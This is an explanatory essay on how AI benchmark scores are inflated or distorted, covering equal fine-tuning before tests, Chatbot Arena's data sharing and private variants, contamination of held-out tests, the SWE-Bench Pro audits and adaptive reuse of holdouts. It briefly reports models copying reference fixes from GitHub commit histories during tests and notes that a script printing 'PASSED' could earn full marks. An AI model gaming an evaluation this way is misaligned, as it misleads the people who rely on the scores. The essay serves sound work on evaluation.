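In the cloze format, newer models had no significant lead over older ones on ARC Challenge or HellaSwag, but they led by 11 to 12 points when given the same questions as multiple choice. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorised the answers should also have done better in the cloze format. On MMLU, switching from multiple choice to cloze prompts reduced the newer models' lead to less than a point. The newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and didn't necessarily know more.

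GPQA restricts access to its questions, which makes contamination less likely. Newer models still scored higher on it than older ones, but the gap disappeared after equal fine-tuning. Keeping test questions secret evidently does not remove the advantage of training on the same kind of task.

Lack of practice can also make a model seem incapable. All the Pythia models, which probably had little practice of this kind, scored no better than guessing on MMLU. After fine-tuning, they followed much the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Before fine-tuning, the older models needed about 10²² operations of pretraining to do better than guessing on MMLU, roughly the amount used to train the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they needed only around 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the amount used to train the Pythia model with 410 million weights. Someone who saw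 only the original scores might have concluded that the ability appears suddenly in large models.

### Equal training before testing

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same fine-tuning on relevant tasks before a test, to make up for differences in how much the models have already trained on such tasks. The tester does not need to know what was in any model's training data.

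Giving models the same extra practice makes them comparable only if the benefit of practice levels off. If one model has already seen a million practice questions and another has seen none, giving each 100,000 more will make them equal only if practice beyond the first 100,000 questions adds almost nothing. Older models caught up with newer ones on MMLU and GSM8K, which suggests that this was roughly true for those tests. When a gap remains, it is hard to tell whether one model is better or the other still needs practice. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, newer models kept a lead of 2.4 points after fine-tuning. But its questions have ten choices, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the test questions to four choices, the lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

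The follow-up by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, looked at whether different benchmarks would agree about which models are best. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings before and after. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

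Before fine-tuning, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put roughly 24% of pairs of models in opposite orders on average. After fine-tuning, the average τ was 0.76, and the share fell to about 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Fine-tuning could have created this agreement by making the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against that. Before any fine-tuning, they ranked the base models by how well they predicted new text from 2025, and this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (an average τ of 0.78). However, their models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and much of the agreement may reflect that larger models learn more. The results are therefore weaker evidence about two leading commercial models of similar size.

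Zhang and colleagues say they measure a model's potential rather than its performance out of the box. Potential matters to a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form uses the model as it is, so the ordinary score may be more useful to them.

The choice of practice data can also change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Some tests, such as the AIME competition problems, have no official training set.

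Wang and Heckel therefore trained models on the test questions, without the answers. They first used reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer, to teach the model the format. They then used the majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues on the test questions, rewarding each answer that matched the model's most common one. Training on the test questions could inflate scores, so they also trained models on half of a test and scored them on both halves. The two scores were almost the same.

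They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. Those versions had published scores about 27 points higher on average than the base model's. After equal practice, the lead almost disappeared. Some of the original gap may have come from differences in setup, since the earlier scores came from several papers. One exception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, had learned from the output of a stronger model and kept its lead, which shows that the procedure does not simply make all models equal.

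### Closed models and agent tasks

The tester needs to be able to train every model in the comparison, and commercial developers often make that difficult. For example, a fair comparison of Composer and Claude on CursorBench would require giving Claude the same kind of training Composer has had, which an outsider couldn't do without Anthropic's cooperation. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies for this and hope the method will encourage them to make fine-tuning easier. Until they do, the method is mostly useful for comparing open models.

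Agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, are a harder problem even with open models. Each practice task needs a working software environment and a reliable way to check the result. The harness also matters, because a model may have practised with one set of tools and not another. It is unclear what such practice teaches, and two studies from 2026 support different answers.

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested models that other teams had fine-tuned on records of agents fixing SWE-bench-style bugs. Django accounts for 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so they built three new kinds of task from Django's code. A model had to write a missing function from its description, complete a half-written one, or find and repair a broken one. If the fine-tuning had improved general programming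 ability, the fine-tuned models should have done better on these tasks than the models they started from.

Shibaev and colleagues found little or no improvement on the Django tasks or on a separate set of programming puzzles. When they fine-tuned models on each Django task themselves, training on one task did not improve results on the others.

These models had learned to work as agents, but the new tests gave them a single prompt and no tools. The tests were therefore unlikely to detect improvement in skills such as searching through a codebase. The result is strong evidence that a better SWE-bench score doesn't imply better coding in general, but weaker evidence that the models had learned nothing useful beyond SWE-bench.

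Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, report much broader gains. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of them, the agent had to change an existing codebase, as in SWE-bench. The other 700 took place in a command-line environment, like those in the Terminal-Bench benchmarks. The reward was the share of requested features that passed hidden checks, or zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before.

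| Benchmark | Before | After | What was new compared with training |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | Only the tasks |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | Larger features |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | Harness |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Harder tasks, open internet |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | Harder tasks, open internet |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | Harness, projects lasting hours |

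Mehta and colleagues collected the training tasks before four of the six benchmarks came out, and found no overlap between the tasks and any of the six. Kimi improved least on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark most like the training tasks, possibly because its developer had already trained it extensively on that popular format.

The researchers also compared the model's work before and after training. On DeepSWE, the original model's failed attempts typically passed 86% of the checks for the requested features. The model would leave out a requirement or test only the cases its code already handled. The trained model did this less on the tasks it newly solved. The improvement seems to reflect more than familiarity with the test, because checking one's work against the whole request is useful in almost any programming job.

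All three researchers work at Surge AI, which produced the training tasks and has an interest in showing that they are valuable. They ran each benchmark only once after training, and the gain on SWE-Marathon was from one task to five out of 20. Still, the pooled improvement on the three independent sets of tasks released after the data was collected was significant. All six benchmarks consist of automatically checked technical tasks on a computer, so the study doesn't show whether the gains would extend to, say, planning a research project.

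If Mehta and colleagues are right, giving models equal training before an agent test could make them substantially better at the work, as well as removing an unfair advantage. The test would then measure how quickly they learn from 1,700 tasks. The training also used 64 high-end processors for a single model.

### Live voting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed set of questions to leak, because its visitors type whatever they like. A developer can still prepare for it by learning what sort of thing visitors ask and what sort of answer they vote for.

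Some developers have openly trained on the same kind of task as the test. In *Arena Learning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a simulated Arena to train a Microsoft model called WizardLM-β. Their model and several stronger ones answered the same prompts, and another language model acted as the voter. Where WizardLM-β lost, they trained it on the winning response, then repeated the process with the improved model. They copied the way the test works but tried to keep test items out of the training data by removing prompts that closely resembled items in several benchmarks, including their own test set.

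Real Arena prompts are even more useful, partly because some reappear word for word the next month. Prompts also repeat within a month. In a sample of 197,217 conversations, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that deduplication removed about 20% of the prompts on average, and 26.5% in March 2025.

Developers have unequal access to these prompts. A company that runs its model through its own API receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses the number of comparisons each company's models took part in to estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%. These shares can overlap because Arena sends each prompt to two models.

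The differences had several causes. On some days, models from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while those from Reka, a smaller company, reached at most 3.3%. Companies could also collect more prompts by entering more models, including private ones that appeared under false names before release. When the researchers entered three variants of their own instead of one, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

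In the fine-tuning experiment, Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The experiment also included a mixture with 30% Arena data.

| Share of Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Almost three quarters of the gain came with the first 30%. The MMLU scores neither improved nor fell steadily, and the 0.6-point difference between the first and last rows could be due to chance.

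OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the responses in this experiment, and its preferences may differ from those of Arena's visitors. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The researchers disclose this and explain that they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than commercial rivals.

### Arena's reply and its later rules

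Arena disputed several of the findings, including the claim that Arena data can improve performance by 112%, which is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard. Arena correctly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with a model as judge, so the result doesn't measure how far a model would rise on the live leaderboard. But ArenaHard's prompts come from Arena, and the increase is much too large to be chance, so it is reasonable to expect some benefit in the live vote, though its size is unknown.

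The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data concerned open models. Arena put the share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose weights are public but which are less open in other ways, for a total of 38.6%.

The argument about private variants was more serious. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and a developer could choose which one to release after seeing the scores, so part of the winner's lead might be luck. Arena replied that any developer could test variants, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that the effect was small. It calculated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes gave an advantage of about 11 rating points, which would fade as new votes came in.

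New votes would correct a lucky score, but they wouldn't remove the advantage of choosing the variant that Arena's visitors like best. Arena considers this selection good because it helps developers find their best models. Whether it does depends on whether the model Arena's visitors prefer is also the best one for other people.

The software blogger Willison (2025) quoted a statement in which Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version separately. Arena later defended private testing on the grounds that it published only the released model's score. Willison objected that companies could still try dozens of models and publish the one with the highest score.

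Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model it tested anonymously before release now has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from comparisons.

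Developers can still test several private variants, new or leading models can still appear more often than others, and Arena still gives developers data from these tests. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, limited this data to a sample of up to 20% of the votes. In the 2026 version, Arena mentions no limit and says that it shares conversations with developers "to help them improve their models". Even a small advantage could affect which model ranks first. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) shows that reversing three carefully chosen votes in a set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change the top model.

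### Overfitting or better service

In the experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, training on Arena data made the model much better on ArenaHard, which the researchers treated as a held-out set. The paper describes this gain as overfitting, but a model that overfits in the usual sense learns accidental details of its training examples and then does worse on new examples from the same source. Some ArenaHard prompts may have had near-copies in the training data, since Arena prompts often repeat, but repeats at the measured rate could explain only a small part of the 26-point gain.

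A better description is that the model became more specialised in what Arena's visitors want. Such specialisation helps those visitors, as it helps Cursor's customers, and it should also help people elsewhere who ask similar questions.

However, many people use chatbots differently from Arena's visitors, who are disproportionately software developers. Arena also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes most long documents. A lawyer who wants a model to compare two contracts may learn little from the visitors' votes. The votes also record only which of two answers a visitor preferred, and a visitor who asks about an unfamiliar subject may not notice a mistake.

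The data also affect comparisons between companies. Suppose two developers have equally good models, but one has ten times as many Arena prompts to train on. Its model will probably rank higher and be better for Arena's visitors, but a business choosing between the two for customer service would be wrong to conclude that it is better at conversation in general.

One could test how far the gains extend by repeating the fine-tuning experiment with prompts from people who don't use Arena, such as nurses or accountants, and having them judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the model trained on Arena data still won, it would have learned something broader than the tastes of Arena's visitors.

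Arena could also give every developer the same prompts to train on. This would make the ranking fairer to smaller companies. But it would probably also lead more of them to train their models to please Arena's visitors, so a high rank would be no more useful to a lawyer choosing a model for contract work.

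## Held-out tests and how they stay held out

A lawyer who doesn't trust Arena's ranking could write her own held-out test of 200 questions about contracts. To stop models from training on the questions, she could keep them secret, so that nobody can post them online or paste them into a chatbot. Or she could ask only about contracts signed after the model's training cutoff. Those questions can be public, because the developer had finished collecting data before they existed. She could also write a program that generates new contracts with known flaws as needed, and replace any that leak. With any of these methods, a model trained on the same kind of task would still have an advantage.

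### Secret items

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 100 programming tasks in November, 24 of them public and 76 private. Practising engineers wrote the tasks as requests for changes to 87 open-source projects, and the reference solutions are sealed, unlike the public fixes in SWE-bench. A model's training data may include the projects' code but should not include the solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, too close to separate statistically. The weakest of the seven models scored about 32%.

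A private test becomes less secret as soon as someone runs it, because the model has to receive the questions. Models like Claude and GPT-6 Astra run on servers owned by their developers or cloud partners. Pigott ran every model five times on each task, so some developers have probably received all 76 private tasks. They don't train on API traffic by default, but the tasks now stay out of training only if the developers keep to their terms. Keeping the solutions sealed helps, though Zuo and colleagues showed that a model can learn a lot from questions alone.

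Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, allows a model on its leaderboards only the first time the model's developer encounters the prompts. Taken literally, this rule would stop a company from entering a second model on the same prompts. Yet one of Scale's leaderboards lists two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Scale may have tested them at the same time, but it does not explain how it applied the rule.

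A benchmark with both public and private items can help reveal leaks. If a later model does much better on Pigott's 24 public tasks than on the 76 private ones, it may have trained on the public ones. But the comparison is not very sensitive. If each task were scored as solved or not, and a model solved about 60% of them, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of √(0.24/24 + 0.24/76), or about 11 points, so only a gap of more than about 22 points would stand out from chance variation. Partial credit and repeated runs would lower that threshold somewhat.

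### Items newer than the model

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench are dated tests in the same format as SWE-bench. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes both as continuously collecting fresh problem reports from public repositories to limit contamination. OpenAI stopped collecting data for GPT-6 Astra on August 6, 2026, so its training data cannot include a bug first reported and fixed that September.

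This protection expires as newer models are trained. That September bug would be a fair test of GPT-6 Astra but perhaps not of its successor. Comparing two models requires items newer than both, which can leave very few. For example, the AIME mathematics competition has 30 problems a year, so a model that gets half of them right has a score with a standard error of 9 percentage points.

New test items can also be reworded versions of old ones. People who set competition problems reuse known techniques, and programmers repeat the same mistakes across projects. Most CodeForces problems had semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. A problem written for next month's contest could easily have them in data collected years ago.

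A date also doesn't stop a model from looking up the answer during the test. In tests like SWE-rebench, the hidden checks come from the original fix, so the fix is already online when the item enters the benchmark. A tester who uses such items has to cut off the model's web access.

### Items generated by rule

ZebraLogic is a set of computer-generated logic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and what they own. A puzzle with five houses and four attributes has 120⁴ possible arrangements, or about 207 million, and each allows many sets of clues. A tester can therefore generate as many new puzzles as she likes.

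ZebraLogic's puzzles are generated, but the published test is a fixed list, and by 2026 about half of it had turned up in Olmo 3's training data. Replacing the old puzzles with new ones protects a generated test. A fresh batch would have removed any advantage Olmo 3 had from seeing the published ones.

Generating new test problems would not remove what the model had learned about the generator. When Olmo 3 trained on half of the MuSR murder mysteries, which also come from software, its accuracy rose just as much on the other half. Its accuracy would probably have risen about as much on new mysteries from the same program. A public generator is also convenient for training, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires problems whose answers a program can check, and the generator supplies an unlimited number of them.

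Saha and Choudhury assert, without testing it, that even synthetic test items will be contaminated once developers have trained on nearly all available text. This is too strong if they mean exact copies, since a puzzle generated from random numbers today cannot be in last month's training data. The claim is more plausible if they mean that new items will follow patterns the model has already seen in training. A high score on fresh ZebraLogic puzzles is good evidence that a model can solve puzzles of that type, but a claim about its reasoning in general requires tests on unfamiliar kinds of task.

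### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-Bench Pro

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) described 1,865 programming tasks, some public and some secret, in three sets. They hoped that licences would keep even the public tasks out of training.

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 public repositories | Tasks and scores published |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other public repositories | Private, for later checks on overfitting |
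| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from start-ups | Tasks private, scores published |

The public repositories have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues reasoned that this would discourage companies from training on the code. It may discourage them, but it can't stop them. The held-out set is only partly secret, because the original code and fixes are on the web and Scale has kept only its choice of tasks and its descriptions of them private. The code itself is private only in the commercial set.

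On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. When OpenAI checked for contamination, no model reproduced a complete fix from SWE-Bench Pro.

The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presented an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done using Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the feature that the model was supposed to build. In one task, the original programmers had mistakenly made an "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of". The benchmark had copied their test, which expected the mistaken behavior, so a correct solution would fail.

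In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a test called DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some models had copied SWE-Bench Pro solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every past change to the code. After the replacement, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 to 76 points on the index, overtaking Claude Opus 4.8.

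OpenAI published its own audit in July. It reported that the best pass rate on the public set had by then risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the set. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The estimate could be low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

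### What the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% can show

With 731 tasks, each of the two scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance cannot explain a 57-point rise. Models, together with the software around them, became far better at passing these tests, but the scores alone don't show how much of the improvement came from better programming.

Part of the rise has to do with the starting point of 23.3%, which was GPT-5's score in the original paper, where models could take at most 200 turns. GPT-5 at its High setting now scores 41.8% on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard. With some exceptions, Scale ran the models there with up to 250 turns and no limit on cost. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 17.6% to 42.7% between the paper and the leaderboard. If GPT-5 can gain more than 18 points from a different setup, almost a third of the rise could have happened without any new model.

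Scores also depend on the harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with only a command line and 54.7% in Codex, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. GPT-5's scores in the two harnesses differed by 25 points. OpenAI does not say which harness produced the 80.3%.

Copying explains another part, at least for some models. While repairing the benchmark, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI found that one leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked GitHub, only 237 of those results held up. The other 114 would account for 15.6 points on the full set. Not every model copied to the same extent. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs. Unlike contamination, this kind of copying happens during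 the test and doesn't require the model to have seen the answer in training, but it inflates the score in the same way.

The broken tasks make the 80.3% score, or about 587 solved tasks, harder to interpret. If 30% of the tasks were broken, only about 512 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 75 or so broken ones. It could have done so without cheating, because "broken" includes tasks whose tests were too easy to pass, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. But some models may also have remembered or copied the original fix.

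The commercial set gives some evidence that much of the improvement was real. Outsiders could not have put its tasks in training data by publishing them, and GitHub had no fixes to copy. Morph, which sells AI coding tools, has a page titled *SWE-bench Pro* that relays Scale's September 2026 score for Muse Spark 1.1, the leading model on both sets.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set |
|---|---:|---:|
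| GPT-5, 2025 | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.1, 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% |

The best score on the commercial set nearly tripled. If exposure to the public tasks had caused most of the rise in the public score, the gap between the two sets should have grown much more than it did, from 8.4 points for GPT-5 to 10 for Muse Spark 1.1. Looser limits on turns and practice on other programming tasks may have raised both scores. The gap also doesn't measure contamination, since the start-ups' code may be harder to work with.

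Dan and colleagues have since released a revised version, SWE-Bench Pro V2. They repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. In one of the repaired tasks, a model had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but models that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app". After the researchers added the missing rule, all five systems they checked solved the task, which none had solved before. They also removed the commit histories and blocked all network access except to the model.

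Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the remaining 642 tasks (99.4%) under these conditions. Copying during the test can't explain this score, but memory might explain some of it, because the fixes were public before any of these models existed, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge. The rise from 80.3% to 99.4% also isn't evidence of further progress, since many of the instructions now contain information that the models previously had to guess.

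All these faults came to light because the 731 tasks were public. Scale made the 858 held-out tasks and the 276 commercial ones in much the same way, so they probably contain similar faults. Keeping these tasks private protects them from being used in training, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for faults. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard have an audit trail containing audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. The makers of a private test could do most of this by letting an independent auditor see the items, or by publishing them after their last use.

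### Wear from repeated use

A held-out test can become less reliable even if no developer sees its items, because the scores still give developers information about the test. Suppose a developer has 20 variants of a model, each of which would solve 50% of new tasks, and tests them all on the same 500 held-out items. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above 50%. The developer can then announce a score of about 54% for a model that is no better than the other 19.

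Variants of one model usually succeed and fail on many of the same items, so they share some of their luck. If their scores had a correlation of 0.75, the winner's advantage from luck would be half as large, about 2 points. The developer can remove that advantage by testing the winner on fresh items.

Selection can also make scores too low. Pigott chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current frontier models. Dan and colleagues chose 51 tasks for a "Hard" split of V2, mostly because at least two of five model families had failed them. If a model solves a task half the time and the benchmark's makers include the task because the model happened to fail it, the model still has an even chance of solving it on the next run. A later model could then seem to have improved without being any better. Results can vary considerably between runs. When Dan and colleagues ran three open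 models in three harnesses, about 65% of the variation in success came from differences between runs that the task, model and harness did not explain.

Reusing a held-out test can make its scores less reliable more quickly if a developer uses each score to decide what to submit next. After k submissions to a test with n items, the error of the best score grows on the order of √(log k / n) if the submissions were fixed in advance, but it can grow on the order of √(k/n) if they depend on earlier scores.

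For an extreme example, suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions with secret answers. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 files of random answers and sees each file's score. Whenever a file scores below 50%, she reverses all its answers, which brings the average score to about 51.8%. She then makes a new file with the most common answer to each question among these files. It will score about 64%, though on new questions she would still get 50%. With 20 random files instead of 100, the final score would be about 56%, a larger gain than the best-of-20 selection produced.

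No developer would work this way with a programming benchmark, but a team does something similar on a small scale when it keeps every change that is followed by a higher score and drops the rest.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a remedy called the reusable holdout. The analyst works freely with a training set but can consult the held-out data only through a program. In one version, the program compares a result on the training set with the corresponding result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it confirms the training result, which reveals very little about the held-out items. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget.

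The gain can be large. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the number of items needed by a related method grows with the square root of the number of queries. A hundred times as many queries would then require ten times as many items, whereas an error on the order of √(k/n) would require a hundred times as many. However, *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the number of items. These are growth rates, so they don't mean that 500 items could handle 250,000 bad hypotheses.

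The guarantee also assumes that the analyst sees only the program's replies. A developer whose servers process the test can read the questions, and adding noise to the scores does not prevent this. The method would suit a benchmark whose operator runs downloaded models on her own computers. For models available only through an API, it is safer not to reuse the items.

### A procedure for testers

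The lawyer can put most of this into practice without special equipment.

1. She decides how to reach the model before she types anything. A downloaded copy on her own computer is safest, because nobody else receives the questions. Otherwise she can use an API or business account, after checking that her firm has not opted in to training and finding out how long the provider keeps the data.

2. She tries out her prompts on spare questions that will not be in the test, and never in a consumer chat window. Balloccu and colleagues warn that researchers may still do this stage in the web interface even when the final test uses the API.

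3. She records the date, the exact model ID, the effort setting, the tools, the harness and any limits on time or turns. Without these, nobody can tell a better model from a more generous setup, as happened with GPT-5's two scores on SWE-Bench Pro.

4. She puts a canary string in every file. She could also add it to each prompt, so that it stays with the question in the provider's logs, though the string might reveal to the model that it is being tested.

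5. She checks what the model can reach during the test. For *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build AI agents, a program searched everything visible to the agent for leaked answers before any scored run. It produced 348 hits across seven tasks, and a person who read them found no real leaks. Many came from the phrase "ground truth", which agents had used for examples of their own. If the model can run code, she should also grade its work on a separate, clean copy of the system. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks on the original SWE-Bench Pro by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED".

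6. She fixes the number of questions beforehand. Suppose two models give different results (one right and one wrong) on 20% of her questions. With 200 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(0.2/200), or 3.2 points, so she could not be confident about a gap of less than 6 points. To establish a 5-point gap she would need about 307 questions. If she instead looked at the results five times along the way and stopped as soon as one model seemed significantly ahead, her chance of a false alarm would rise from 5% to about 14%.

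7. She uses each question only once with any one developer's models. If she needs several runs to average out luck, she does them in the same session.

8. She writes more questions than she needs and sets some aside at random. Suppose she has 600, uses 300 now and locks away the rest. If next year's version gets 85% on the old questions and 75% on the reserved ones, the 10-point gap is about three standard errors, and the likeliest explanation is that the old questions, or close equivalents of them, have reached the training data. The 75% is then the score to trust, and she can publish the old questions so that other lawyers can check them for mistakes.

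## Testing models in settings that are new to them

The model wouldn't have seen the lawyer's reserved questions, but they might not be very new to it. If it has trained on thousands of questions about contracts, it has probably already learned what it needs to answer another one about a vague termination clause. An item is novel to the extent that a model can't solve it with what it learned in training, so the same item can be more novel for one model than for another.

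Two tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI competitions, probably stopped being new to models even though the foundation kept the scoring tasks private. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. Every task was different, but the private tasks were similar to the public ones, and software could check the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer could ask a model to invent similar tasks and solve them, train on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeat this until it had covered millions of tasks.

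The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or any colours. In its reasoning, the model still labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had learned the format well, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

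### One puzzle in four degrees

In a familiar puzzle, you have to measure exactly 4 litres using a 3-litre jug, a 5-litre jug, a tap and a drain. It takes six moves. You fill the large jug, fill the small one from it, empty the small one, pour the remaining 2 litres into the small one, refill the large jug, and top up the small one from it, which leaves 4 litres in the large jug.

A tester can make the puzzle newer in four ways.

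| What is new | Altered puzzle | Use of the old solution |
|---|---|---|
| The item | Jugs of 7 and 11 litres, measure 8 | The same six moves work |
| The surface form | A dax holds 3 wugs and a fep holds 5, with every action described in invented words | The same six moves work, once the model recognises the puzzle |
| The rules | The original jugs, but every pour from one jug to the other spills a litre | The six moves leave 1 litre in the large jug |
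| The kind of task | A screen with two coloured columns, six unlabelled buttons and no stated goal | No use until the model finds out what the buttons do and how to win |

The first version shows why an unseen item need not be novel. Perhaps nobody has published the puzzle with 7, 11 and 8, but a model that has learned the original only has to change the numbers. The third version has a different solution, which is to fill the small jug and pour it into the large one twice. Each pour adds 2 litres, for a total of 4. This takes only four moves, so the length of the solution would not explain why a model that solves the original fails here.

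The order of the four versions is only a rough guide to how new they are to a model. The fourth might be less new than the third to a model that has been trained on thousands of games with unlabelled buttons. A tester can also combine versions, for example by hiding the leaky rule behind the buttons.

It is hard to measure how far a task is from training data that nobody outside the company can inspect. For its next test, ARC-AGI-3, the foundation measured how far its own tasks were from each other. It checked whether one program could solve two games in half the length of their separate solutions combined, or less. For example, if each solution took 300 lines and a joint program took 300 or fewer, the games were probably too similar. The two ordinary jug puzzles would fail this check badly, since a single program can solve both.

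### Altered problems

Researchers have altered known problems for years to find out whether models had memorised them. In 2024, Scale AI introduced GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic word problems that matched the public benchmark GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to about 8 points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models at the time showed little or no drop. A model that did equally well on both sets had probably not relied on memorised answers, but because only the individual problems were new, it could still have had a great deal of practice at school arithmetic.

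*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on familiar tasks with changed rules. The tasks included addition in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 rather than 89, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and a version of Python that counts from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 and other models of the time usually did better than chance, but much worse than under the ordinary rules. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that a model had understood the changed rule, since it might otherwise have failed only because it misread the rule.

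*MATH-Perturb* (2025) tested models on two new versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems, one that could be solved in the original way and one that could not. On the versions that needed a new method, accuracy fell by 16.5 points for OpenAI's o1-mini and 12.9 points for a Gemini 2.0 model. Some of the wrong answers came from applying the original method where it no longer worked. However, many of the altered problems were also harder, so the whole drop can't be attributed to memorisation.

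Languages suit these tests because a tester can change the surface, such as the spelling, separately from the rules. *LingOly-TOO* (2025) started from Linguistics Olympiad puzzles, in which the solver works out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. It systematically replaced the spelling so that a model could not use any prior knowledge of the language, but still had to do the same reasoning. A tester who also wants new rules can invent a language with a word order or a way of marking plurals that she has never come across elsewhere.

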